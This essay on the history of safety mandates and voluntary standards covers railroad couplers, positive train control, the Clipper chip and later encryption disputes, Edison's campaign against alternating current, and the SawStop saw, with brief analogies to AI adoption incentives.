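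By mid-1898, six months after the deadline, 68% of cars had the new couplers. The railroads said the depression of the 1890s had left them unable to buy equipment. The act let the Commission extend the deadline for good cause, and in December 1897 it had granted two more years, provided that companies reported their equipment every six months, according to Monthly Catalog's *Extension of time to comply with sec. 1 and 2*. Invention & Technology credits Congress with the extensions, but the Commission ordered them. Two years later the railroads asked for another year. Labour organisations also gave their side at the Commission's hearing, which was reported in a newspaper preserved by Utah Digital Newspapers. The Commission then allowed seven months.

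The final deadline passed on 1 August 1900. Four days later, at Promontory, Utah, a Southern Pacific brakeman named Johnson had to couple a locomotive to a dining car. Both had automatic couplers, but of different makes that would not join automatically, so he went between them and lost his hand. A federal appeals court found that the railroad had obeyed the law, since each coupler worked with others of its own kind. In 1904 the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, holding that railroads could use any design as long as their couplers worked with one another. Congress had already amended the act in 1903 to say this explicitly.

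By the middle of 1903, about 98.5% of locomotives and cars had automatic couplers and 81% had train brakes, according to Chest of Books' *Railway Equipment*. The 1903 amendment required working power brakes on half the cars in each train. As more cars were equipped, the Commission raised the share to 75% in 1905 and 85% in 1910.

### How much of the fall was due to the law?

*The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald 1993), a history published by the modern railroad regulator, reprints the yearly counts of trainmen killed and injured while coupling cars. Dividing those counts by the number of trainmen gives these rates.

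| Year | Coupling deaths per 1,000 trainmen | Coupling injuries per 1,000 trainmen |
|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 1.73 | 48.7 |
| 1895 | 1.20 | 38.5 |
| 1897 | 0.91 | 29.1 |
| 1899 | 1.01 | 28.3 |
| 1901 | 0.78 | 11.4 |
| 1904 | 1.06 | 13.8 |
| 1908 | 0.70 | 11.1 |

Aldrich's death rates for 1895 and 1901 match those in this table. His figure for 1889 equals the table's figure for 1893, so it may belong to the later year. He finds that deaths from falls and overhead obstructions, the main dangers of hand braking, dropped from 3.25 per thousand to 2.03 by 1901.

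More than half of the decline in coupling deaths through 1901 had happened by 1895, almost three years before the first deadline. Some railroads were already buying the new equipment, partly because it let them handle trains more efficiently. The depression probably helped too. Railroads employed 12% fewer trainmen in 1895 than in 1893, and companies that are laying people off have few beginners, who get hurt most. Aldrich notes that safety worsened in the boom years of later decades, when turnover was high. Coupling deaths in Britain also fell by about a fifth between 1889 and 1901, although British railways still coupled most of their freight wagons by hand.

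The injury figures are stronger evidence that the mandate worked. Between 1899 and 1901, a period that included the final deadline, the injury rate fell by 60% while the number of trainmen grew by 17%. The gain came so late partly because a joint between two cars is automatic only if both have automatic couplers. With these couplers on 68% of cars, fewer than half of all joints would be automatic, but with them on 98.5% of cars, 97% would be. Converting the last third of the cars therefore did more for brakemen than converting the first two-thirds, and companies had the least reason to convert that third voluntarily, since it included the holdouts.

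Reporting was poor throughout the period, but any improvement would have raised the later figures and hidden part of the gain. The law did not address other dangers. Trainmen's deaths from causes other than coupling and hand braking rose from about 2.8 per thousand in 1895 to 4.5 in 1901, so the overall death rate went up even as the new equipment spread.

### Positive train control

On 12 September 2008 a Metrolink commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth, in Los Angeles, and entered a single track where a Union Pacific freight train was coming the other way. Both trains were traveling at more than 40 miles an hour when they collided, and 25 people died. The Metrolink engineer had sent a text message 22 seconds before the impact.

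Accident investigators had been recommending some form of automatic train control since 1969. At Graniteville, South Carolina, in 2005, a crew left a switch in the wrong position and a passing train ran into parked rail cars. Nine people died, most of them from chlorine that escaped from a ruptured tank car. About a month after the Chatsworth collision, Congress required positive train control (PTC) by the end of 2015 on main lines with regular passenger trains and on the busier freight lines that carried poison gases such as chlorine.

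A PTC computer on the locomotive stores a map of the line's slopes, signals and speed limits. It finds the train's position by satellite and by counting wheel turns. Radios beside the track transmit the settings of signals and switches, and the dispatching office sends the limits of the track the train may use and the locations of any work zones. The computer keeps recalculating the train's stopping distance from its speed, weight and length. If the engineer does not slow down in time, the computer gives a warning and then applies the brakes.

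The calculation has to be continuous because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. A freight train that needs a mile to stop from 60 miles an hour needs about a quarter of a mile from 30. At Chatsworth, a working system would have braked the commuter train before the red signal. PTC does not prevent collisions with cars at road crossings or derailments caused by a broken rail.

Like the 1893 act, the 2008 law set out what the equipment had to do and required it to work across company boundaries, so that a locomotive could run from one railroad's tracks onto another's without losing protection. The equipment had to prevent collisions between trains, derailments from excessive speed, entry into work zones, and movement through a wrongly set switch. The big freight railroads agreed on a shared band of radio frequencies and a common system, supplied by Wabtec, the successor to Westinghouse's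 air brake company. Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, had already developed a different system for its busy line between Washington and Boston, so trains using both networks needed equipment for both.

In January 2010 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) estimated that positive train control (PTC) would cost between $9.5 billion and $13.2 billion over twenty years, depending on the discount rate. The agency valued the accidents PTC would prevent at between $440 million and $674 million, about one-twentieth of the cost.

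A rough check gives a similar result. Investigators have counted about 300 deaths over half a century in accidents that PTC could have prevented, or six a year. The government then valued preventing one death at $6 million, so preventing all six would be worth $36 million a year, far less than the costs of several hundred million. Rare disasters are hard to include in such a calculation, as they were in EPA's figures for chemical plants, but Graniteville would have had to be many times worse to close this gap. The FRA could not drop the requirement because Congress had put it in the statute.

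### A missed deadline and a conditional extension

The railroads were far from ready in 2015. No supplier was selling a finished system on this scale when the law passed. The railroads had to map tens of thousands of miles of track, equip thousands of locomotives and write software that worked with neighbouring railroads' software. Work on radio antennas paused while federal officials sorted out the required reviews of historic and tribal sites.

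In May 2015 an Amtrak train in Philadelphia entered a curve at 106 miles an hour, where the limit was 50, and eight people died. That section of track did not yet have PTC. That autumn, several freight railroads told Congress that they could not lawfully run without PTC after the deadline, and would stop carrying passenger trains and poisonous gases on the affected lines. Congress extended the deadline in October, two months before it was due to take effect.

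The new law moved the deadline to the end of 2018. The FRA could allow up to two more years, but only for a railroad that had installed all its hardware, acquired its radio frequencies and made specified progress in training and testing. Railroads had to report how many locomotives, radio towers and miles of track were ready, and the FRA published the figures. Only a handful had finished by the end of 2018, and the rest needed the extra time.

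During the delay, in December 2017, an Amtrak train derailed near DuPont, Washington, while taking a 30-mile-an-hour curve at close to 80, killing three passengers. Installing PTC also brought risks. In February 2018, workers had switched off the signals on a line at Cayce, South Carolina, to install it. A freight crew left a switch set for a siding, and an Amtrak train ran into the freight train parked there, killing two of the Amtrak crew.

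On 29 December 2020 the Federal Railroad Administration announced that positive train control (PTC) was operating on all 57,536 miles of route that required it. Freight railroads alone say they spent more than $10 billion on it. The accidents that PTC prevents were already rare, so it will take many years to measure how many lives it saves.

### The brake rule that did not survive

Westinghouse's improvement of 1887 sped up the brake signal but still sent it through the air pipe, so delay became a problem again as trains got longer. Time's *Air Brakes*, on a later Westinghouse design, reported that a delay of as little as nine seconds could make cars buckle and leave the track, and that every car in a train needed the new brake to get the full benefit. Electronically controlled brakes send the signal along a cable, so all the cars brake at once.

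In July 2013 a runaway train carrying crude oil destroyed the centre of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and killed 47 people. In May 2015 the US Department of Transportation required long trains of tank cars carrying the most flammable liquids to have electronically controlled brakes to run faster than 30 miles an hour, with the first deadline in 2021. The department estimated that the brakes would cost $492 million and bring benefits of $470 million to $1.1 billion, a far better ratio than for positive train control (PTC).

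The railroads disputed the benefit of electronic brakes. In a conventional train 6,000 feet long, an emergency signal moving at about 900 feet a second reaches the last car in nearly seven seconds, during which a train at 40 miles an hour covers about 390 feet. But many trains already had a device or second locomotive at the rear that could start the signal from that end too. The signal then reaches every car within about half the time. So the gain from electronic brakes depends heavily on which existing trains one compares them with.

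In December 2015 Congress ordered independent reviews of the electronic brake requirement and told the Department of Transportation to repeal it if the costs exceeded the benefits. In 2017 a National Academies committee said it could not firmly conclude from the department's tests whether electronic brakes performed better in an emergency. Forecasts of oil traffic had also dropped, which reduced the expected benefit. The department withdrew the requirement in September 2018. The Associated Press later found that officials had left out up to $117 million in avoided damage. The department acknowledged the error but said that correcting it would not have changed the decision.

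An overheated wheel bearing caused the February 2023 derailment at East Palestine, Ohio, which released toxic chemicals. Some commentators blamed the repeal, but the withdrawn rule would not have covered that train, which carried mixed freight and too few tank cars of flammable liquid.

### Why two mandates held and one did not

Positive train control survived despite having the worst cost-benefit ratio of the mandates, so cost-benefit analysis does not explain which ones lasted. It lasted because Congress had written it into law soon after a disaster, and only Congress could remove it. The brake rule came from an agency, and within seven months Congress had ordered that agency to reconsider it.

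Agreeing on a design beforehand mainly made adoption faster. By 1893 the railroads had already chosen a coupler that several manufacturers could make, so they only had to buy and fit it, whereas in 2008 they still had to develop much of what the law required. This suggests that a regulator who wants a quick change should first get the industry to run its own trials, as the car builders did, and set the deadline once a working design exists. But the car builders took twenty years to reach that point, and they might have taken longer without pressure from campaigners.

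The need for compatible brakes pushed railroads to adopt the new ones. Once most cars had them, neighbouring railroads could refuse cars that did not. Electronic brakes on an oil train did not benefit other trains, and railroads that used them would have had to keep specially wired locomotives and cars together. AI developers also face a coordination problem, but one company's model does not have to connect to another's, so there is no obvious equivalent to refusing cars without the new brakes.

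Railroads missed the first deadlines of both successful mandates, by two years and seven months for couplers and by five years for PTC. Companies that expect an extension will wait. The Commission and Congress limited this danger by requiring regular reports, and the FRA could give extra time only to companies with equipment already in place. Such conditions are practical when the regulator can count things like couplers, locomotives and miles of track. Extensions still reward slow companies somewhat, since a railroad that finished early had paid sooner for a system that protected its trains only on equipped track.

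The timing of the opposition also mattered, because opponents of a mandate have most to gain from attacking it before companies have to comply. By the time Congress reconsidered PTC in 2015, the railroads had spent billions of dollars on it, and a repeal would have wasted the money. Few if any of the oil trains had electronic brakes when the department withdrew its rule, more than two years before the first deadline. EPA also dropped its 2017 duty for chemical plants before any company had to comply.

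## When buyers can refuse the government's design: the Clipper chip

After 1900, a railroad that kept its old couplers broke the law and risked losing the traffic it exchanged with neighbouring railroads. A government that only recommends a design cannot threaten buyers with either consequence. In April 1993 the Clinton administration recommended the Clipper chip for telephone encryption. The chip was meant to keep a conversation secret from everyone except the callers and officials with legal authority to listen. Anyone could refuse it, and by 1996 nearly everyone outside the government had. In 2001 the federal agency that had issued the Clipper standard published another encryption standard, which people all over the world now use.

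### Who held the keys

Encryption scrambles a message with a secret number called a key, and only someone with the right key can unscramble it. In 1992 AT&T was preparing to sell a device for around $1,000 that would encrypt ordinary phone calls. American courts were approving nearly 1,000 wiretaps a year for criminal investigations, and officials feared that cheap encryption would make them useless.

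According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study by a committee of outside experts, the administration saw three options. It could do nothing, promote encryption weak enough to break, or promote strong encryption and store spare keys securely. It chose the last, called key escrow. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, designed the chip.

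| Party | What it held |
|---|---|
| NSA | The encryption method, Skipjack, which it kept secret |
| Each telephone device | A chip with its own permanent key |
| Commerce Department | Half of a copy of each chip's key |
| Treasury Department | The other half |
| Police with a wiretap order | A recording of the call and the chip's serial number |
| Buyer | The device, but no copy of the key |

Police who recorded an encrypted call would take the chip's serial number and their legal authorisation to both departments, get half of the key from each, and combine the halves to decrypt the conversation. One chip's key was enough to hear both sides. Because the key was split, no single corrupt official could use it. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) stressed that the chip gave officials no new authority to listen to anyone.

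The chip did offer buyers real protection. Skipjack's keys were 80 bits long, compared with 56 for the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the usual commercial method. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so Skipjack had 16.8 million times as many as DES. In 1998 a machine built by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, found a DES key in 56 hours. At the same speed, a comparable search for an 80-bit key would take more than 100,000 years.

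Whether Clipper made people safer depended on the threat. Officials worried about kidnappers and terrorists, while most buyers of business telephones worried about competitors and thieves. The National Research Council observed that escrowed encryption gave more privacy than an ordinary phone call, which anyone could tap in an apartment basement, but less than equally strong encryption without escrow.

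### Purchasing, a voluntary standard and export rules

The government first promoted Clipper through its own purchases. AT&T agreed to use the chip, and the White House announced that the Attorney General would buy several thousand devices. In February 1994 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, made the design a federal standard, but even federal agencies could choose whether to use it.

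Officials also used export controls. The United States treated strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed permission to sell it abroad. At first the White House offered to consider exports of Clipper devices case by case. The White House (1994) then decided to allow exports of key escrow products more generally. In 1995 the administration proposed a similar arrangement for software. Companies could ordinarily export products with 40-bit keys, and the proposal would have allowed 64-bit keys if an approved body held spare copies. The administration had still not settled the criteria in early 1996.

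This approach could have worked through increasing returns. Large government orders would have made the chip cheaper, and people would then have bought it to talk securely with those who already had it. But there had to be enough early buyers to start that process, and criminals had to find Clipper convenient enough to use too. Otherwise the police would have held keys mainly to the conversations of government employees.

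Some officials doubted from the start that a voluntary scheme would be enough. The privacy group EPIC obtained a February 1993 briefing paper from the FBI, the NSA and the Justice Department, which concluded that government access would work only if all encryption products provided it, and that this would require legislation. In public, the White House called the programme voluntary but left possible legal limits on stronger encryption to a later review, as "a fundamental policy question", which gave buyers reason to suspect that the programme would not stay voluntary.

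Congress did require another kind of access in October 1994, when it ordered telephone companies to make their networks accessible to lawful wiretaps and authorised $500 million towards the cost. The companies were few and already regulated, and customers could not easily avoid them. The law left people free to add their own encryption, so it did not solve the problem that had led to Clipper.

### Why buyers refused

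Buyers could not examine Skipjack, the chip's encryption method. The government invited several outside experts with security clearances to study it. They found no shortcut for breaking it, but their time and resources were limited, and other cryptographers could not check their conclusion. Buyers therefore had to trust the NSA, whose job included breaking other people's codes. Skipjack has held up reasonably well since the NSA published it in 1998.

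The experts' review also left open whether the rest of the system worked. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found that a user could defeat the escrow feature and keep the encryption. This undermined the government's case more than a flaw in Skipjack's secrecy would have, because a criminal could get strong protection from a chip the government had paid to develop. Supporters argued that few people would take the trouble, and they may have been right, but criminals who expected the police to listen were the most likely to try.

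Clipper's key escrow also gave the buyer nothing. A company might want a spare key to its stored files in case an employee lost the original or left, and some companies were already selling systems that let employers keep such keys. But a phone call is over once the callers hang up, so only an eavesdropper, lawful or not, needs to recover it. With Clipper, the government held the spare keys and users could never obtain them.

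Buyers had other ways to encrypt their communications, some of them free. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, had released the encryption program PGP in 1991, and copies spread abroad over the internet. Foreign companies sold products that used DES, a published encryption method available worldwide. AT&T itself offered telephone devices with its own encryption and no escrow. Devices with and without Clipper could still work together by agreeing on a shared method at the start of a call, so buyers did not face the pressure to adopt a compatible design that railroads had faced with couplers.

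Foreign customers had even less reason to accept a design whose keys were held by two American government departments. The National Research Council called purchases by foreign governments for secure communications "highly unlikely". In 1996 Lotus, a software company, tried a compromise in the export version of its Notes program. That version used 64-bit keys but gave the NSA the means to learn 24 of the bits, which left 40 for the agency to search. The following year, Swedish officials were embarrassed to discover that their parliament was using it.

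A day after the announcement, the PRIVACY Forum's *Special Issue on "Clipper" Encryption System* (1993) published a call for public debate from a group of computer professionals. NIST received 320 comments on the draft standard, only two of them in support. When the government went ahead anyway, the EFF (1994) accused it of pursuing Cold War interests at the expense of privacy. In a Time/CNN poll of 1,000 Americans in March 1994, 80% opposed the chip after hearing a description of it, and two-thirds thought protecting the privacy of calls more important than preserving police wiretaps.

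Sales figures are better evidence than polls, because answers about an unfamiliar device can change with the wording. By early 1996 AT&T had sold between 10,000 and 15,000 of its telephone security devices, in a country with well over 100 million phone lines. That total covers four models, some without a Clipper chip. The government was the main buyer of the model that used only Clipper. AT&T left the chip out of its product literature, though it did not hide it, so a customer had to know enough to ask.

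Government purchasing worked better within the government, where the Defense Department could tell its staff what to use. The department sought 750,000 Fortezza cards, which applied the same encryption and escrow to computer data. That was at least fifty times the number of telephone devices AT&T had sold. Netscape and Oracle planned to support the cards in their software, but private companies showed little interest in buying them.

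### The 1996 report and the end of the export controls

Congress had asked the National Research Council to study encryption policy, and 13 of the committee's 16 members received security clearances for the work. Those 13 concluded that the public could debate the main issues without classified information. This mattered because officials had often suggested that critics would agree with them if they knew what the government knew.

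The National Research Council recommended that no law prohibit any form of encryption within the United States, and that the government relax export controls without abolishing them. It found some merit in escrow but advised against promoting it aggressively, because nobody had run such a system on a large scale and there was no evidence that it would solve the most serious problems police faced. The committee proposed that the government first try escrow for its own needs.

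Its suggestion for mobile phones dealt more directly with what buyers wanted. Phone companies could encrypt the radio link between a handset and the network but leave the call readable inside the network, where police with a court order could tap it. This would protect most customers by default from eavesdroppers with radio receivers, so they would have less reason to buy stronger encryption. A determined criminal could still get it, but with more trouble. The approach would have kept most wiretaps working without asking anyone to buy a device with a government key.

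The administration gave up its export leverage in stages. In late 1996 it moved commercial encryption off the munitions list and let companies export products with 56-bit keys for two years if they promised to develop key recovery, a looser form of escrow. It dropped that condition in 1998. In January 2000 it allowed companies to export retail encryption products of any key length to most customers after a technical review. Clipper's failure was only one reason for the change. American software companies had argued that the controls were costing them sales to foreign rivals, and by then online shopping also depended on strong encryption.

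### An open competition for the next standard

By 1997 DES was becoming too weak, and NIST needed a replacement. It invited anyone in the world to submit a design instead of asking the NSA for another one. Designers had to publish their methods and let everyone use the winner royalty-free.

NIST accepted fifteen candidates in August 1998. Cryptographers, including the designers of rival candidates, then spent two years attacking them. They found a weakness in Deutsche Telekom's submission during the first conference. Others survived attack but ran slowly on cheap smart cards. NIST chose five finalists in 1999 and asked attendees at a conference the following spring which they preferred. Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, received 86 favourable votes, ahead of Serpent with 59.

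The vote was not binding, but NIST also chose Rijndael in October 2000 and published it as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in November 2001. NIST explained its reasons in a long public report. Like Clipper, the standard was for federal agencies, and private companies could ignore it, but they adopted it because it was strong, fast and free, and because experts outside the government had failed to break it. In 2003 the NSA approved it for classified information. Chip makers later added circuits to speed it up, which gave users another reason to stay with it.

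Clipper and AES are useful to compare because NIST issued both as voluntary federal standards, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of openness, since AES also had no spare key. If NIST had run an equally open competition for the best escrow system, foreign companies would still have hesitated to buy a product that let American officials read their messages. An open process can convince buyers that a design works as described, but it does not remove a feature they dislike.

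DES shows that buyers do not always need a fully open process. IBM developed it in the 1970s, and the NSA influenced its design and kept some of the reasons secret. Critics suspected a hidden weakness and complained that the keys were too short. Banks and other businesses adopted it anyway, partly because they had few alternatives. The complete method was also public, only users held the keys, and no one had found a hidden way in (a back door). Researchers later learned that the NSA's changes had strengthened DES against a type of attack they had not known about when it was designed.

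This kind of trust can also do harm. In 2006 NIST included a random-number generator promoted by the NSA in its recommendations. The next year, cryptographers warned that the generator's designer might be able to predict its output, but some products used it until 2013, when leaked NSA documents strengthened the suspicion. NIST then advised against using it and later withdrew it. Buyers had accepted a design with a suspected back door because most did not know about the risk. The episode made them more suspicious of later standards.

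### Ordering the supplier: Britain in 2025 and 2026

Governments have since shifted their attention from telephone buyers to the companies that store people's data and carry their messages. In January 2025 the British interior ministry, the Home Office, secretly ordered Apple to provide access to data in its iCloud storage service. It did so through a technical capability notice under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which lets the government require companies to maintain the means to comply with warrants.

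The dispute centred on Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that encrypts files end to end, so only the user's own devices hold the keys and Apple cannot read the files. After the Washington Post disclosed the order, Apple stopped offering the feature to British users instead of changing it, as AP (2025) reported. Apple also challenged the order at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance.

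A tribunal ruling described the order as covering iCloud users worldwide, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data*. The ruling relied on "assumed facts" because the government would not confirm the order. American officials objected, and the Home Office replaced the order with one limited to British users. In October 2025 the tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because of this change, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*.

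Apple brought another challenge in July 2026. The government said that it supports strong encryption but that police must be able to reach communications to protect the public from terrorism, serious crime and child sexual abuse (Henrys, 2026, *Apple launches new legal challenge*). Its lawyers also argued that even confirming the order would damage national security. The tribunal's judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), rejected that argument on 19 November but accepted that some details could stay secret. The order remains in force, and the tribunal expects to hold a final hearing in 2027, according to TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order*.

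Apple's refusal still gave the British government part of what it wanted. Without Advanced Data Protection, Apple holds the keys to most ordinary iCloud backups and can respond to a warrant. British customers who wanted the stronger protection must go without it, while users elsewhere keep it. The order has had less effect on messages, because iMessage and FaceTime remain end-to-end encrypted in Britain. Anyone determined to hide a file can also encrypt it before uploading it.

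### Scanning messages in the European Union

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law against child sexual abuse that could have required companies to scan private messages, including encrypted ones. Critics call it Chat Control. National governments dropped the explicit scanning obligation from their negotiating position in November 2025. *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) quotes critics who argued that the new version would still pressure companies to scan voluntarily.

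A separate temporary rule had allowed voluntary scanning since 2021. It expired on 3 April 2026 after the European Parliament rejected an extension. When the Parliament reconsidered the extension in July, members favored rejecting it by 314 to 276, but rejection needed 361 votes, according to IBTimes UK's *EU Backs Chat Control Extension*. The Parliament then excluded communications to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". Bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"* explains that "will be" also rules out scanning a message on the sender's phone before the app encrypts it.

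National governments accepted the change on 23 July, with 25 of the 27 in favour, according to tportal's *'Kontrola chata'*. The temporary rule now runs until April 2028.

Negotiators are still working on a permanent law. Talks in late September ended without a deal. In *Chat Control 2.0 Trilogue Update*, Breyer (2026), a long-standing opponent of the proposal, credited public pressure and the Parliament's firmness for this. By late November the negotiators had provisionally left encrypted messages out, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). They still disagreed about whether companies could scan for previously unknown images and for adults grooming children, and whether a judge should have to approve scanning of particular suspects. The next meeting was due on 8 December.

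The EU has so far kept the voluntary approach for services that can already read their users' messages and left the others alone. The police lose some evidence as a result, and it is hard to know how much because nobody can count the abuse images inside encrypted messages. The approach also gives offenders a reason to switch to encrypted apps, the same weakness that Clipper had.

### When people accept a design they could refuse

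Buyers are most likely to adopt a voluntary design when it serves them at least as well as the alternatives, given its price and drawbacks. AES met this test, but Clipper did not. The success of commercial systems that kept spare keys for employers suggests that people objected to escrow only when someone else held the key and they got nothing in return.

Buyers also need a way to check the design, or a reason to trust whoever checked it. Publishing the design helps more when capable people have an incentive to find faults, as the rival teams in the AES competition did. A panel chosen by the government can help, but it reassures buyers less if the government also wants the design adopted. People may discount a genuine safety argument when the person making it would gain power or sales if they agreed.

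If a design mainly protects people other than the buyer, a government can pay the extra cost for the products it buys for its own use. The design will not spread much further unless those purchases make it cheaper or better for everyone else. The government can also subsidize the design, or make it the default in a service people already want, as the National Research Council suggested for mobile phones. If these measures are not enough, it has to place a legal duty on the supplier, which may respond by withdrawing the product, as Apple did in Britain.

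Readable reasoning in AI models has some of Clipper's disadvantages as a product. Much of its safety benefit goes to the public, and a customer who never sees the reasoning has little reason to pay more for it. Customers might value being able to check how a model reached an answer, but they could do so only if the developer showed them the reasoning. Companies can also download models released for anyone to run, so readable designs would have to compete with free substitutes, as Clipper did.

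## Telling safety arguments from sales arguments: direct against alternating current

Buyers of the Clipper chip had reason to discount a safety argument from a government that wanted access to their calls. Americans faced a similar problem in the late 1880s, when Thomas Edison, whose companies sold direct-current lighting, said that his competitors' alternating current was killing people and that the law should restrict it. Alternating current did kill people, but a restriction would also have protected Edison's business.

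### Why alternating current travelled further

Direct current flows one way, while alternating current reverses direction many times a second. Edison opened a power station in lower Manhattan in 1882 and sent out direct current at about 110 volts, which suited his lamps. At that voltage he could serve customers only within about a mile, because the thicker wires needed to reach farther cost too much.

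Power is voltage multiplied by current, and the heat lost in a wire grows with the square of the current. A company that delivers the same power at ten times the voltage needs a tenth of the current and loses a hundredth as much in the same wire. Or it could use a wire with a hundredth of the copper and lose the same share of its power as before.

For safety, a high-voltage system needed a way to lower the voltage before the current entered homes. A transformer does this with two coils of wire around an iron core, but it needs a changing current. In 1886 George Westinghouse began selling systems that sent alternating current through the streets at about 1,000 volts and lowered it to 50 at each building. He could then serve small towns and suburbs that Edison could not reach cheaply. *Thomas Edison, The Battle of the Systems* describes alternating current as having marked disadvantages in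 safety but allowing efficient transmission over long distances on relatively cheap wire.

### Deaths, dogs and the electric chair

In 1888 New York's streets were full of overhead wires. Some carried telegraph and telephone signals. Others powered arc lamps, very bright street lights that ran at thousands of volts, on direct current in some systems and alternating current in others. Insulation rotted and wires fell across one another. In April a boy named Moses Streiffer was killed when he touched a dangling telegraph wire that was in contact with a lighting line. Overhead wires killed several more people that spring.

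On 5 June the New York Evening Post printed a letter from Harold Brown, a little-known electrical engineer, who said companies used alternating current only to save money on copper. He wanted the city to limit alternating current to 300 volts. A company that cut its street voltage from 1,000 to 300 would have needed about eleven times as much copper to keep its losses the same, while Edison's mains already ran below 300 volts.

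Other engineers replied that Brown had no evidence, so he set out to gather some in Edison's laboratory, with help from Edison's assistant Arthur Kennelly. At Columbia College on 30 July, he gave a large dog a series of direct-current shocks of up to 1,000 volts, which it survived, and then killed it with 330 volts of alternating current. The comparison was poor because the earlier shocks had weakened the dog. A few days later, Brown killed more dogs with alternating current alone.

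New York had just decided to replace hanging with electrocution but had not settled which current to use. In December Brown killed two calves and a horse with alternating current at Edison's laboratory, to answer the objection that dogs weigh less than people. The state chose alternating current and hired Brown to supply the equipment. Westinghouse would not sell to him, so he obtained used Westinghouse generators with help from Thomson-Houston, a competitor that also sold alternating-current systems. In August 1889 the New York Sun published letters taken from Brown's desk. He had presented himself as independent, but the letters showed that Edison's company and Thomson-Houston had been helping his campaign.

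That October a lineman, John Feeks, died among the wires above a Manhattan street as a lunchtime crowd watched. The next month Edison published "The Dangers of Electric Lighting" in the North American Review. He wrote that he would like to prohibit alternating current altogether, and that burying high-voltage wires would only move the deaths to manholes and houses.

The campaign changed little. New York City never adopted Brown's limit, and a bill to limit voltages failed in Virginia, although Edison testified for it. In August 1890 New York State executed William Kemmler in the first electric chair, and the executioners had to apply a second shock because the first did not kill him. In 1892 Edison's company merged with Thomson-Houston to form General Electric, which sold alternating-current systems and dropped Edison's name. Westinghouse lit the Chicago World's Fair with alternating current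 in 1893, and the company building a large power station at Niagara Falls chose it the same year.

In *Heroes, Herds and Hysteresis in Technological History*, the economic historian Paul David (1992) argues that Edison campaigned against alternating current to slow his competitors' growth while he and his partners sold their interests in electric lighting. On that view, a safety campaign can benefit its sponsor financially even if the restriction it calls for never passes.

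### What was true in Edison's warning

Edison was right that alternating current is more dangerous than direct current at the same voltage. In the middle of the twentieth century, the engineer Charles Dalziel measured the largest current at which volunteers could still let go of a conductor they were holding. For men, the average was about 16 milliamperes of alternating current and 76 of direct. Edison also seems to have believed what he said. In a private letter of 1886, before the public campaign, he predicted that Westinghouse would kill a customer within six months of installing a system of any size. He had put his own mains underground from the start, at considerable expense.

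His comparison was misleading, though, because it confused the type of current with the voltage. Direct current at the thousands of volts used for some arc lamps could also kill. Alternating current reached Westinghouse's first customers at less than half the voltage in an Edison house. Edison's company was also less strict about the voltage of direct current when it had a product to sell. In 1890 it bought Frank Sprague's electric railway business, whose streetcars drew about 500 volts from bare overhead wires.

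The best argument for restricting alternating current was that a transformer fault could put the full street voltage on the wires inside a house. Elihu Thomson, the chief engineer at Thomson-Houston, proposed connecting the low-voltage side of the transformer to the ground, which gives stray current an easier path than a person's body. Better insulation reduced other dangers. In New York, after the lineman John Feeks died, the city cut down many unsafe overhead wires and companies moved their lines underground. Insurers and engineers agreed on a National Electrical Code in 1897, which from 1913 required grounding on ordinary household supplies.

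None of these measures favoured Edison's system. Low-voltage direct current was arguably the inherently safer design, but it needed a power station every mile or two and a great deal of copper. Insulation and grounding kept people away from the high voltage but did not remove it. They needed maintenance, and people still die when that maintenance fails. Direct current survived for a long time in cities that had already installed it, and Manhattan's last customers kept it until 2007.

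### Bootleggers, Baptists and competitors' costs

Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) gives a general explanation of how people concerned with safety and people seeking profit come to support the same rules. Yandle joined a federal agency in 1976 expecting to teach regulators some economics, and was surprised that some companies feared he would remove costly rules. He compared these companies to bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally. Baptists supported laws closing bars on Sundays for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported the same laws because they closed competing sellers.

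Regulators have their own reason to accept such a law, because a simple, uniform rule is cheap to enforce. Brown's 300-volt limit would have appealed to them because an inspector could check it with a meter. Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers do not need to cooperate or even know each other, but Brown made the Baptists' safety argument with help from people who stood to profit from the limit.

In a 1983 article on raising rivals' costs, the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a company can gain from a rule that raises its own costs, as long as it raises competitors' costs more. Suppose a rule adds $10 to a company's cost per unit and $50 to its competitors', and the market price rises by $30. The company earns $20 more on every sale and its competitors earn $20 less. The company does not have to lose money first, as it would in a price war. The voltage limit would have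 been even better for Edison because it would have added nothing to his costs.

Neither theory helps to decide whether the safety claim is true. Alcohol does harm people, whoever profits from closing the bars.

### The saw that stops on contact with skin

A table saw has a spinning blade that sticks up through a flat table, and users push wood into it by hand. In 1999 Stephen Gass, an American inventor, found a way to stop the blade when it touches skin. The saw puts a small electrical signal on the blade. A body conducts electricity much better than dry wood, so contact changes the signal and triggers a brake. The blade stops within five thousandths of a second, usually leaving a small cut.

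Gass tried for several years to license the device to saw makers. In 2003, he and his colleagues also asked the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to require such protection on every table saw. According to *Statement of Commissioner Robert S. Adler*, the licensing efforts failed, so they started selling their own saws under the name SawStop in 2004.

The commission proposed a performance standard in 2017 and a revised version in 2023. In the test, a probe standing in for a finger would have approached the blade at one metre a second, and the saw could have cut it no deeper than 3.5 millimetres. At that speed, the probe would travel 3.5 millimetres in 3.5 milliseconds, so a saw could have passed only by detecting it and reacting almost at once.

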